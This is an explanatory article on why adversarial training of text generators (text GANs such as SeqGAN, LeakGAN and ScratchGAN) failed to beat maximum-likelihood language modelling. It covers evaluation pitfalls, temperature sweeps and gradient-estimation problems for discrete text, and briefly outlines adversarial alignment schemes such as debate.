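# Why text GANs mostly failed, and what that predicts for adversarial alignment schemes

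## What is a text GAN, and why was it expected to beat ordinary language-model training?

A text GAN (generative adversarial network) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other to produce human-like text. One network, the generator, writes sentences. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a sentence came from human text rather than from the generator, and the generator is trained to write sentences that the discriminator scores highly. Researchers built many such systems between about 2016 and 2020, hoping to improve on ordinary language-model training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of existing text, but the ordinary method continued to work better. These results still matter because several proposals for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, also train models against one another.

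### Next-token prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. It works through the text token by token, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text x with tokens x_1 to x_T is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

A network that predicts the next token from the earlier ones (the prefix) therefore defines a distribution over whole texts. Maximum likelihood training (MLE) adjusts the network to raise the probability of each next token in real text. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, the sum of −log p(x_t | prefix) over the training data, as the survey *Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) describes. A true next token adds 0.69 to this loss if the network gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6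 if the network gave it 0.01. Every position in every sentence supplies a target, and ordinary calculus gives the gradient (the direction in which to change each parameter).

A language model generates text by sampling a token from its predicted distribution, appending it to the prefix and repeating. The temperature controls how random the sampling is. It divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, so a temperature below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and one above 1 spreads it out. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) prints samples from one likelihood-trained model of news text at four temperatures. At 2.0 the syntax breaks down. At 1.0 the sentences are grammatical but wander, at 0.7 they read well and still differ from one another, and at 0 the model produces the same sentence about a company's share price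 every time.

### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed a different way to train a generator and tried it on small images of digits, faces and objects. Their generator G turns random noise into an image. Their discriminator D takes an image x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks act on one quantity, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training lowers:

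min_G max_D V(D, G) = E_{x ~ p_data}[log D(x)] + E_{x ~ p_G}[log(1 − D(x))]

Here E is an average, p_data is the distribution of real data, and p_G is the distribution of the generator's output. The first term is high when real examples get high scores, and the second is high when generated examples get low scores.

Suppose the generator stays fixed and the discriminator becomes as good as possible. A single x contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_G(x) log(1 − D(x)) to the total, and a little calculus gives the value of D(x) that makes this largest:

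D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

The ideal discriminator scores an example 0.75 if it is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output, 0.5 if it is equally common in both, and 0 if only the generator produces it. The score depends only on relative frequency, with no separate standard of quality.

Substituting D* into the objective gives −log 4 + 2·JSD(p_data ‖ p_G), where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. Lowering this expression therefore moves the generator's distribution towards the data, and the game ends when the two distributions match and D outputs one half everywhere.

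The proof that training reaches this end point relies on generous assumptions. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) notes that the game converges if both players can be updated "directly in function space", which means changing their outputs freely rather than through a network's shared parameters. Real training alternates a few discriminator updates with one generator update, with the aim of staying near this ideal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found one departure from it. Early in training, the discriminator can confidently reject nearly every generated sample, and log(1 − D) then goes flat and gives the generator almost no gradient. They had the generator maximise log D instead, which has the same end point but gives a stronger gradient early on.

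### Why try this on text?

During likelihood training, the model predicts each word from a real prefix, but during generation it has to continue a prefix it wrote itself. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. One odd word produces a prefix unlike anything in the training data, which makes the next prediction worse, and errors accumulate along the sentence. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) point out in *Training Language GANs from Scratch* that a GAN generator avoids this mismatch because it learns from its own samples.

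Bengio and colleagues had already proposed a simpler remedy in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). At each position during training, they randomly fed the model either the real previous token or one it had sampled. But the target was still the next word of the real sentence, which may not fit the words the model has sampled. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has so far written "I took a walk", scheduled sampling trains it to add "walk" again.

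Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best solution to the scheduled sampling objective is not the true distribution. In the extreme case where every previous token comes from the model, the best solution for a two-word text ignores the first word when predicting the second. Researchers concerned about exposure bias therefore had reason to look for a remedy whose best solution was the true distribution.

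It is still unclear how serious this problem is. The literature review in *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites some work that questions the size of the effect in open-ended generation and other work that links it to hallucination in translation. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats it as a problem for current models, which continue generating from their own flawed reasoning.

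Huszár's second complaint about maximum likelihood is more general and applies even to a model without exposure bias. Maximum likelihood minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL[P‖Q], which is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples x from P, where P is the distribution of real text and Q is the model. Because the average is over real text, it penalises the model heavily for giving a real sentence almost no probability, but very little for giving some probability to rubbish.

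A language model can produce gibberish fairly often with little effect on its training loss. If 90% of its samples follow the distribution of real text exactly and the other 10% are gibberish, KL[P‖Q] is only −log 0.9, or about 0.105 for a whole sentence. That is roughly 0.005 per word in a twenty-word sentence.

People judge a generator the other way round, by drawing samples from Q and asking whether each looks natural. Huszár models such a judge as someone with an accurate sense of P. The more surprising a sample is, measured as −log P(x), the worse it looks to the judge. Minimising average surprise alone would favour a model that only repeats the most likely sentence, so he subtracts the entropy of Q, a measure of its variety. The result is KL[Q‖P], the same divergence with P and Q swapped. In the gibberish example it is infinite, because the model produces things that real text never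 contains.

When the model is too simple to match the data, the two directions of KL divergence produce different errors. Minimising KL[P‖Q] makes the model cover everything in the data, but also fill the gaps between with implausible text. Minimising KL[Q‖P] makes it keep to the parts of the data it can imitate well and drop the rest. KL[Q‖P] can't be minimised directly, because nobody can evaluate P on a new sentence. The Jensen–Shannon divergence lies between the two, and adversarial training approximately minimises it using only samples. Huszár used this to explain why GAN images looked so good, and concluded that adversarial strategies were the best choice for generation.

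He noted in his paper that both divergences are zero when Q equals P, so the choice between them matters only to the extent that the model falls short of the data, and a better model has less to gain from switching. He also wrote that it was unclear how to apply adversarial training to discrete data such as text. He recommended giving up some variety for fewer implausible samples, but lowering an ordinary language model's temperature does nearly the same thing without extra training.

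The strikingly realistic images GANs were producing also encouraged researchers, and nearly all the early text papers open by mentioning them. They hoped, too, that a discriminator could measure quality where no measure existed. Ranzato and colleagues had trained generators directly on BLEU, a score that counts the short word sequences a text shares with human references. BLEU suits translation, where references exist, but a poem or a chatbot's reply has no reference to match.

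### Policy gradients and the SeqGAN recipe

In an image GAN the discriminator's gradient shows how to nudge each pixel so that the picture looks slightly more real. No such nudge exists for a word, since there is generally no token a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Most text GANs went round the obstacle with a policy gradient, a method from reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). The generator samples a sentence, the sentence earns a number R as its reward, and the update raises the log-probability of the sampled tokens in proportion to R:

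∇E[R(x)] = E[R(x) · ∇log p_G(x)]

Training makes highly rewarded sentences more likely. Implementations usually subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward, so that sentences scoring below it become less likely. The reward is only a multiplier in the gradient estimate, so no gradient has to pass through the sampling step or the discriminator, but the estimate is very noisy.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, combined these parts into the recipe that most later work modified:

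1. Train the generator on real text by maximum likelihood.
2. Sample sentences from it and train the discriminator to tell them from real ones.
3. Sample new sentences from the generator and score them with the discriminator. The discriminator can judge only finished sentences, so to value the token at a given position, let the generator complete the sentence from that point several times and average the scores of the completions.
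4. Update the generator by policy gradient, with those averages as rewards.
5. Sample fresh sentences from the improved generator, as many as there are real examples, retrain the discriminator on both, and return to step 3.

SeqGAN's generator was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time, and its discriminator was a convolutional text classifier. Both were small by present standards. The stability of training depended heavily on the balance between steps 4 and 5. When the generator received many updates for each discriminator update, it improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training was stable when the discriminator learned from the new samples straight away.

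Yu and colleagues first tested SeqGAN on artificial data. They used an LSTM with random parameters as the "true" source, drew 10,000 sequences of twenty tokens from it as training data, and measured how improbable each trained generator's output was under that source, so lower scores are better. Maximum likelihood scored 9.038, scheduled sampling 8.985, policy gradient with BLEU as the reward 8.946, and SeqGAN 8.736. They then trained on 16,394 Chinese quatrains and asked 70 experts to say which of 60 poems a person had written. The experts judged the real poems human-written 60% of the time, SeqGAN's 54%, and the likelihood-trained model's 42%.

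These numbers were encouraging, and the poem test is hard to dismiss as an artefact of an automatic metric. But every test measures the quality of single samples. The artificial-data score is Huszár's average surprise without the entropy term he added to protect variety.

### The successors

Later systems kept the two players and changed how the discriminator's verdict reaches the generator.

- MaliGAN, which Che, Li and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, weights each sampled sentence by D/(1 − D), rescaled within the batch, so that only relative quality counts.
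- RankGAN, from Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, replaces the real-or-fake classifier with a ranker that compares sentences with a human-written reference.
- LeakGAN, from Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator while the sentence is still being written.
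- MaskGAN, from Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018), in *MaskGAN*, has the generator fill in blanks in real text and gives it a reward for each token.
- RelGAN, from Nie, Narodytska and Patel (2019), in *RelGAN*, drops the policy gradient for a smooth approximation to sampling (the Gumbel-softmax), and uses a generator with a larger memory.

MaliGAN's weighting, D/(1 − D), equals p_data/p_G when the discriminator is ideal. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues, crediting Che and colleagues, show that a policy gradient with this reward is the maximum likelihood gradient. With a perfect discriminator, MaliGAN is therefore a more roundabout and noisier way to do ordinary training. Any advantage has to come from a learned, imperfect discriminator that generalises, giving useful scores to sentences that the training text does not cover. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues hypothesise that this can happen.

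### Three alignment schemes with the same shape

In adversarial reward modelling, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and both are trained in the same run. The language model is rewarded for high scores, and the reward model is rewarded for scoring reference or human-preferred answers higher than the language model's.

In attacker-versus-target training, one model writes prompts meant to get harmful or forbidden output from another. A classifier or a third model judges the reply. The attacker gets a reward if the attack succeeds, and the target gets one if the attack fails.

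In debate, two models, often copies of the same model, argue for opposing answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. Each debater earns reward when the judge picks its answer.

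## Did text GANs fail, and how was that established?

Text GANs could produce readable text, but they failed in that adversarial training gave no reliable improvement over a likelihood-trained model of similar size, which took less compute to train and was easier to tune. Experts took more than half of SeqGAN's Chinese poems for human work, and later systems wrote readable news sentences and image captions. The evidence of failure comes from small networks writing single sentences without a prompt, because this was the main task on which the early papers claimed success. Researchers established the failure only in 2018 and 2019, since the first papers used measures that did not detect a loss of variety.

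### What the early papers measured

Most of the early papers reported BLEU scores, which are based on n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). For each n up to a maximum M, let p_n be the share of n-grams in the generated text that also occur in the reference text. BLEU-M is the geometric mean of these shares, multiplied by a factor BP that penalises output that is too short:

BLEU-M = BP · exp((1/M) · Σ_{n=1..M} log p_n)

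Freely generated text has no reference text of its own, so Yu and colleagues computed BLEU against the whole test set. SeqGAN did well. Its poems had a BLEU-2 of 0.739, against 0.667 for the likelihood-trained model and 0.746 for real poems. On paragraphs from Barack Obama's speeches, its BLEU-3 was 0.556, against 0.519 for the likelihood-trained model. But BLEU computed this way depends only on whether each generated phrase appears somewhere in the test set, so a generator that repeated a single test-set sentence would get a perfect score.

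The artificial-data test has the same flaw. It scores a generator by the average surprise of its sequences under the "oracle", the random LSTM that supplies the data, and lower is better. Yu and colleagues treated the oracle as a stand-in for a human judge, but the score lacks Huszár's entropy term, so a perfect generator does not get the best score. Suppose a source produces sentence A 90% of the time and sentence B 10% of the time. An exact copy of the source scores 0.33, while a generator that only writes A gets a better score of 0.11.

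Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Text Generation*, found an extreme case when they trained a generator with BLEU as the reward. Its outputs all shared a single pattern, and they left the results out of their comparison. They attributed the shared pattern to a local optimum in policy-gradient training, but BLEU also didn't reward the generator for leaving that optimum.

The first correction came from SeqGAN's own research group. In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) trained several text GANs and a likelihood baseline in one code base, on 10,000 image captions. To measure variety, they introduced Self-BLEU, which computes each generated sentence's BLEU score against the model's other outputs, so a high score means the outputs resemble one another. LeakGAN had a better BLEU-5 than the likelihood model (0.230 against 0.189), but its outputs were less varied (Self-BLEU-5 of 0.780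 against 0.408). SeqGAN, MaliGAN and RankGAN were worse than the likelihood model on both measures.

Zhu and colleagues also tracked the models during training with a measure based on word embeddings (vectors that represent how words are used). Every GAN reached its best score during the initial likelihood training. Once adversarial training began, only LeakGAN maintained its score, and it returned to likelihood training for five epochs after every ten adversarial epochs.

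### The temperature sweep

LeakGAN's samples had higher quality but less variety than the likelihood model's, so these two scores do not show which model is better. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary language model also raises quality and reduces variety. LeakGAN might have learned something new, or it might have been behaving like a likelihood-trained model at a lower temperature.

Caccia and colleagues devised the temperature sweep to tell these cases apart. They sampled from each model at many temperatures and plotted quality against diversity, which gives a curve for each model instead of a point. If one model's curve is better along its whole length, that model produces better samples at every level of diversity. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much diversity the user wants.

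Caccia and colleagues tried to give the GANs every advantage. Most of the official GAN implementations collapsed so badly that their published results were hard to reproduce, so the team wrote its own, based on SeqGAN. It included optional improvements from later papers, such as LeakGAN's access to the discriminator's features and MaskGAN's token-level rewards. The team ran 300 trials of different GAN settings on each dataset, and one-sixth as many for the likelihood baseline, which used the same code without adversarial training.

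On SeqGAN's artificial-data test, they compared the published GAN scores with those of a likelihood-trained model at three temperatures:

| Model | Oracle score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| SeqGAN | 8.74 |
| RankGAN | 8.25 |
| LeakGAN | 7.04 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 1.0 | 9.40 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.4 | 5.50 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.001 | 4.58 |

At temperature 1 the likelihood model comes last, as it did in the early papers. At 0.4 it beats every GAN in the table, and also the best published score the paper reports, 6.91. The improvement comes entirely from lowering the sampling temperature, which requires no training. Better training can't explain it, because at temperature 1 the model scored slightly worse than the likelihood model in the original SeqGAN paper (9.04).

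But the low-temperature scores do not show that the likelihood model is good. The best score in the table comes at a temperature of 0.001, where the model produces the same sequence again and again. Caccia and colleagues included these figures to discredit the test. When they lowered the temperature too far, the model's loss on held-out sequences from the oracle rose sharply, because the model gave almost no probability to most of what the oracle produces. They found a similar limit on real news text, where samples drawn below a temperature of about 0.5 were so uniform that a second language model trained on them predicted real sentences no better than word frequencies alone would.

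Very high likelihood is a poor guide to quality, even when diversity is ignored. *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020) reports that the sentences to which a language model assigns the highest likelihood often consist of extreme repetition. This undermines the oracle as a stand-in for a human judge, since people do not rate sentences more highly the more predictable they are.

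The evidence against text GANs therefore depends on the curves. Caccia and colleagues plotted the oracle score against the loss on held-out sequences for the artificial data, and the likelihood model was better than SeqGAN, LeakGAN and their own GAN at every level of diversity. One other method, cooperative training, matched the likelihood model on this data, but its objective is close to maximum likelihood, its algorithm is much more complicated, and it did worse on real text.

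For real text they used news sentences and took the GAN scores from Lu and colleagues, several of whom had built SeqGAN and LeakGAN. At a temperature of 0.8 the likelihood model compares with them as follows:

| Source of text | BLEU-5 (higher is better) | Self-BLEU-5 (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Real training text | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| SeqGAN | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| MaliGAN | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| RankGAN | 0.09 | 0.30 |
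| LeakGAN | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Likelihood-trained, temperature 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The likelihood model beats LeakGAN on both measures. It has far better BLEU than the other three GANs but less variety, so comparing it with them requires the temperature sweep. When Caccia and colleagues raised the likelihood model's variety to match theirs, its BLEU was still higher.

They repeated the comparison with two measures that rely on a separate language model. To measure quality, they trained that model on real text and had it score the generated samples. To measure diversity as well as quality, they trained it on the generated samples and tested it on real text, which it predicts badly if the samples leave much out. The likelihood-trained generator again did better than the GANs along the whole curve. It also did better when they replaced temperature with other ways of making samples more predictable,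 such as discarding those the generator gave low probability.

These results count against the original motivation for text GANs. If exposure bias were the main cause of poor samples, likelihood training should do worst on long sentences, where errors can build up most. But likelihood training also beat the GANs on the news sentences, which were the long-text test. Caccia and colleagues concluded that exposure bias did less harm than the difficulties of adversarial training.

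They also found that when likelihood training stopped and adversarial training began, the generator's entropy immediately dropped sharply and its loss on held-out text jumped. This helps explain the early successes. Adversarial training made the generator's output more predictable, which improved scores that ignored variety, and researchers compared it with a likelihood model still sampling at temperature 1. Caccia and colleagues left open whether adversarial training did anything else of value. But their own best GANs had the lowest learning rates and a great deal of likelihood pretraining, so adversarial training had changed them the least.

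### Lucky runs and meaningless text

A few months earlier, *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) had found other faults in the evidence. GAN papers usually reported the best run. Semeniuta and colleagues ran up to 100 trials for each model, then retrained each with its best settings, using seven random seeds. Results varied much more across trials for the GANs than for the language model, and the best result in a search was usually partly due to a lucky seed. If researchers run a GAN many times and a stable baseline once, then report the GAN's best run, the GAN can look better without being better on average.

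They also tested the measures on text they had deliberately damaged. When they removed whole topics from a set of real sentences, neither BLEU nor Self-BLEU detected the loss. BLEU also hardly changed when they deleted words at random, but it did change when they shuffled words, since shuffling breaks up n-grams.

As an alternative, they adapted the Fréchet distance from image research. A separate network turns each sentence into a vector that represents some of its meaning. The measure fits one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the vectors of the real sentences and another to those of the generated sentences, and calculates the distance between them. The distance rose steeply as topics disappeared, but it was weak at detecting shuffled words.

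One pair of models shows how much the choice of measure matters. A GAN that passes smooth outputs to its discriminator instead of sampled words scored 0.197 on BLEU-4, close to an ordinary language model's 0.204. On Fréchet distance, where lower is better, the GAN scored 1.464 and the language model 0.273. Human raters, marking grammar and clarity from 1 to 5, gave the GAN 1.4, the language model 3.37 and real sentences 4.27. One of the GAN's sentences begins "a young woman is sitting on a into into", while the language model produced "the man is playing the accordion".

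De Masson d'Autume and colleagues showed the problem more simply with a 5-gram model, which picks each word by looking up which words tend to follow the previous four and cannot keep track of a sentence's subject. On a scale of 0 to 100, its BLEU-5 was 20.67, and real text scored 20.73. Its Self-BLEU-5 was 19.73, against 20.73 for real text, so it appeared slightly more varied than real text. Yet one of its sentences starts "It's going to finish me off, when a recent poll". Caccia and colleagues had the same trouble with their likelihood model. When they set its temperature so that its BLEU matched that of real text, the samples were incoherent. To get consistently good samples, they had to lower the temperature until BLEU-5 was twice that of real text.

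Pairing BLEU with Self-BLEU is also unsound. Li, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relation between Quality-Diversity Evaluation and Distribution-Fitting Goal in Text Generation*, built a fake generator that usually copies a sentence from the reference set and otherwise outputs random words. The copying raises BLEU, and the random words lower Self-BLEU. With the right mixture, this generator beats real text on both. On news sentences, its BLEU-4 was 0.21 higher than that of real text at the same level of diversity, a larger gap than most of those between competing systems.

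This also weakens some of the evidence against GANs, including the BLEU curves for news text, but not the sweep on artificial data, where the true distribution is known. Li and colleagues proved that some pairs of measures do track closeness to the data, including the oracle score combined with entropy. *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality in Text Generation Models* (Montahaei, Alihosseini and Soleymani Baghshah, 2019) used that pair in a temperature sweep, and likelihood training outperformed SeqGAN, RankGAN and MaliGAN.

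Semeniuta and colleagues' own comparison was less one-sided. They found no GAN convincingly better than the language model, but acknowledged that the language model did not convincingly beat the simplest version of SeqGAN, which gives one reward to the whole sentence. Raters gave that version 3.49 and the language model 3.37, a difference smaller than the variation between the GAN's runs. The GAN also scored slightly better on quality when a separate language model evaluated the samples. But its samples were less varied, with 34,900 distinct 4-grams to the language model's 43,500, and a model trained on them predicted real text less well than one trained on the language model's samples.

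A lower temperature would also produce slightly better samples with less variety, but Semeniuta and colleagues did not try other temperatures. In their search for good settings, low learning rates for the generator kept giving better results. When they judged results by Fréchet distance, the lowest rate did best, and they described using that rate as equivalent to no GAN training.

### ScratchGAN, the best counter-example

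If the best text GANs were those that stayed close to their likelihood-trained starting point, adversarial training had arguably not been properly tested. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues at DeepMind therefore trained a GAN, ScratchGAN, without any likelihood training. Earlier GANs without pretraining had barely done better than random output, but ScratchGAN produced recognisable sentences, thanks mainly to very large batches, a reward for every word and measures to stop the discriminator from memorising its training data.

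ScratchGAN also trained stably, and none of the runs with 50 random seeds diverged or collapsed onto a few outputs. It didn't simply copy its training text, since its samples shared fewer long word sequences with that text than the likelihood model's did. It closed most of the gap between earlier GANs and likelihood training on BLEU and Self-BLEU. It did slightly better than the likelihood model on Fréchet distance, both on news and on WikiText-103, a collection of nearly four million sentences from Wikipedia. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues interpreted this as a trade-off in which ScratchGAN's sentences were less consistent from word to word but a little closer to real text in overall meaning.

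Two details make the Fréchet result less impressive. "Training Language GANs from Scratch" used Fréchet distance to choose ScratchGAN's settings and which saved version of the model to keep, but chose the likelihood model by its loss on held-out text. Each model won on the measure used to select it. ScratchGAN also did not start entirely from scratch, because both its networks used GloVe word embeddings already trained on large amounts of text.

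ScratchGAN did far worse than the likelihood model on perplexity, the standard measure for language models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word on held-out text, so a model with a perplexity of 42 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 42 equally likely words. On news text, the likelihood model scored 42, ScratchGAN 154, and random guessing 5,725. ScratchGAN therefore gave the real next word a probability about 3.7 times lower, on average, than the likelihood model did, which compounds to nearly 200 billion times lower for a twenty-word sentence.

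### Is likelihood a fair test?

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues replied that perplexity favours models trained to minimise it, since it penalises omissions much more heavily than a discriminator does. They suspected that scores from a separate language model might be biased too, since that model is also trained by maximum likelihood. Montahaei and colleagues also objected to likelihood scores, because a generator that misses one kind of sentence entirely scores terribly, however good the rest of its output.

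Another reason to distrust perplexity here is that researchers calculate it by giving the model the real previous words at every step. A generator therefore gets no credit for recovering from its own mistakes, the ability that text GANs were supposed to add. In *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that their own test, which measured loss per character on Wikipedia text, had this limitation. SeqGAN scored 1.85 bits per character after likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training (lower is better), while the best language models of the time scored 1.19. Most of that gap existed before adversarial training started, so it reflects SeqGAN's small generator more than the adversarial training. Adversarial training caused only the increase from 1.85 to 1.99, and Tevet and colleagues found that the score kept getting worse as the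 training went on.

The objection is right that a high perplexity doesn't prove the samples look bad. Although ScratchGAN's perplexity is nearly four times worse, a reader comparing individual sentences would not see a gap that large. But Goodfellow and colleagues defined the goal of a GAN as matching the distribution of the data, and a generator that did so would also have the best possible perplexity. A high perplexity therefore shows that the generator has missed part of the data.

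Measures that do not use likelihood also mostly favour the likelihood-trained model. Montahaei and colleagues compared how often each n-gram occurs in generated and real text, which penalises generators that repeat themselves. They also calculated a Fréchet distance using BERT, a network pretrained on a large body of text. Likelihood training did best on both measures across image captions, news and film reviews. On captions, the Fréchet distance from real text was 1.97 for the likelihood model and 3.57 for RankGAN, though RankGAN had the higher BLEU. The researchers stopped training each GAN at its best BLEU-4, which may have favoured versions with little variety, so the size of these gaps is uncertain.

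Their experiment on artificial data reproduced SeqGAN's original success: it had the best oracle score, 163.2 per sequence against 167.0 for likelihood training (lower is better). But SeqGAN was further from the true source, at 10.1 against 7.1, on a symmetric distance that counts both missing and implausible sequences.

Even on measures that don't use likelihood, text GANs showed little advantage to justify the extra work of training them. SeqGAN's lead in human ratings was within the variation between runs, and ScratchGAN's lead on Fréchet distance was slight.

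## Why was the learning signal so weak for discrete text?

A text GAN's generator learns from the discriminator's scores, but it gets much less information from them than an image generator does. Choosing a word is a discrete step, so ordinary backpropagation can't calculate a gradient through it. The available substitutes gave estimates that were either very noisy or slightly biased. Early in training, nearly every generated sentence also scored badly, and a low score doesn't show which word caused it. Likelihood training avoids these problems because real text supplies the correct next word at every position.

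### Where the gradient stops

In an image GAN, a small change to one of the generator's parameters, θ, slightly changes the pixels, and that slightly changes the discriminator's score. Both steps are smooth, so the chain rule gives the effect of θ on the score:

dD/dθ = Σ_i (∂D/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂θ)

Here x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The first factor is how much the score would rise if that pixel were a little brighter, and the second is how much a small increase in θ would brighten it. A single image therefore gives a separate correction for every pixel.

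A text generator has an extra step. At each position it computes a score h_i for every word in the vocabulary, then picks one word at random, favouring those with higher scores. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, write this choice in a form that shows where the problem lies. Add to each score a random number g_i, drawn from what statisticians call the Gumbel distribution, and take the word with the highest total:

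y = one_hot(argmax_i (h_i + g_i))

The discriminator receives the result y, a list with a 1 for the chosen word and a 0 for every other word.

Suppose "cat" has a total of 2.0 and "dog" has 1.5. If a parameter change raises the total for "dog" by 0.1, the choice is still "cat", so the discriminator receives the same sentence and gives it the same score. If the change raises the total for "dog" by 0.6, the output changes to "dog". The derivative of y is zero everywhere except at an exact tie, where it doesn't exist. The chain rule multiplies the discriminator's gradient by that zero, so no learning signal reaches the generator.

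The choice of each word is discrete, but its probability changes smoothly. Raising the score for "dog" makes "dog" slightly more common over many samples, so the average reward has a gradient even though no single sentence does. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* listed three possible solutions: estimate that gradient from sampled rewards, replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation, or generate continuous vectors and then decode them into words.

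### Noisy estimates from rewards

SeqGAN and most of its successors took the first route, using the policy gradient described earlier, which is known as REINFORCE. Its formula takes one step to derive. The average reward is the sum of p_G(x)R(x) over all possible sentences x. Since ∇p_G = p_G · ∇log p_G, its gradient is

∇ Σ_x p_G(x) R(x) = Σ_x p_G(x) · R(x) ∇log p_G(x) = E[R(x) ∇log p_G(x)]

An estimate from sampled sentences is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average, but any one sample can be far off.

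Suppose a generator writes a single word, A or B, with probability 0.5 each, and raising its one parameter makes A more likely. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the discriminator gives A a reward of 1.0 and B a reward of 0.8, the true gradient is 0.05. But a sample of A gives an estimate of +0.5, which is ten times too large, and a sample of B gives −0.4, which has the wrong sign.

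Subtracting a baseline b from the reward reduces this noise without changing the average, because the probabilities sum to 1 and so Σ p_G ∇log p_G = ∇ Σ p_G = 0. With b = 0.9 in the example, A's reward becomes 0.1 and B's becomes −0.1, so both samples give exactly 0.05.

In a whole sentence, the reward depends on all the words, so the gradient estimate for any one word varies with the quality of the others, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't remove that variation. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, call estimators of this kind score-function estimators and those that follow the chain rule pathwise estimators. *Gradient Estimation and Variance Reduction in Stochastic and Deterministic Models* (2024) reports that score-function estimators tend to have much higher variance. This may be because the generator gets a derivative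 for every pixel of an image but only one number for a sampled sentence.

### Smooth approximations

Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, proposed the same smooth replacement for the hard choice:

y = softmax((h + g)/τ)

The softmax function turns the totals into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the temperature τ controls how even those numbers are. For three words with totals of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives (0.57, 0.35, 0.08), and a temperature of 0.1 gives (0.993, 0.007, 0.000). A small change in the scores now changes y a little, so the discriminator's gradient can pass through y to the scores.

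This estimate is less noisy than REINFORCE but biased, because it is the right gradient for a generator that outputs a blend of 57% "cat" and 35% "dog", whereas the finished generator must output one word. Lowering the temperature brings the blend closer to a single word but raises the variance, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes. The same paper describes a "straight-through" version, which gives the discriminator a single word but calculates the gradient using the blend, which the discriminator never scored.

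If the discriminator sees the soft outputs, it can distinguish real text from generated text without learning anything about language. Haidar and Rezagholizadeh (2019) explain this in *TextKD-GAN* with a two-word vocabulary. A real word is always encoded as (1, 0) or (0, 1), while a soft output such as (0.6, 0.4) lies on the line between those points, so the discriminator only has to check whether the numbers are whole.

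Haidar and Rezagholizadeh therefore softened the real text too. They trained a separate network to reconstruct real sentences and gave the discriminator that network's soft reconstructions instead of the originals. On 32-character sentences, BLEU-4 rose from 0.30 to 0.38 for simple descriptions of scenes, but only from 0.11 to 0.13 for a more varied collection. They compared the method only with other GANs without pretraining, so the results don't show how it compares with likelihood training.

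Kusner and Hernández-Lobato had also softened their real data, giving the correct character a probability of about 0.9. They trained a GAN on strings such as "x+x-x/x", lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 over the first half of training. Even with five symbols and a maximum of 12 characters, only some samples came close to the training data. Others had several operators in a row, as in "*+-x/x-".

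*ReGAN* (2018) combines the two approaches. It keeps the REINFORCE estimate, uses a smooth approximation only to cancel part of that estimate's noise, and trains an extra network to minimize the remaining variance. It still starts with likelihood training.

### Generating word vectors instead

A generator that outputs word vectors doesn't pick discrete words during training, so it needs neither substitute. In *End-to-End Differentiable GANs for Text Generation*, Kumar and Tsvetkov (2020) represented each word by a pretrained vector and passed the generator's vectors straight to the discriminator. Training was more stable and the results were better than with other GANs, but still worse than with likelihood training. The blocked gradient therefore can't be the only reason text GANs failed. Kumar and Tsvetkov suggested that the remaining gap came partly from generating words one at a time and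 partly from their discriminator's measure of distance, which means something different for text than for images.

Ren and Li (2022), in *InitialGAN*, traced the poor results of earlier vector-based systems to two other faults. The generators tended to ignore the random noise meant to vary their output, so their samples were very similar. Gradients also shrank as they passed back through the layers of both networks. InitialGAN fixes the first fault by randomly switching off part of the generator's input, and the second by rescaling the signals between layers.

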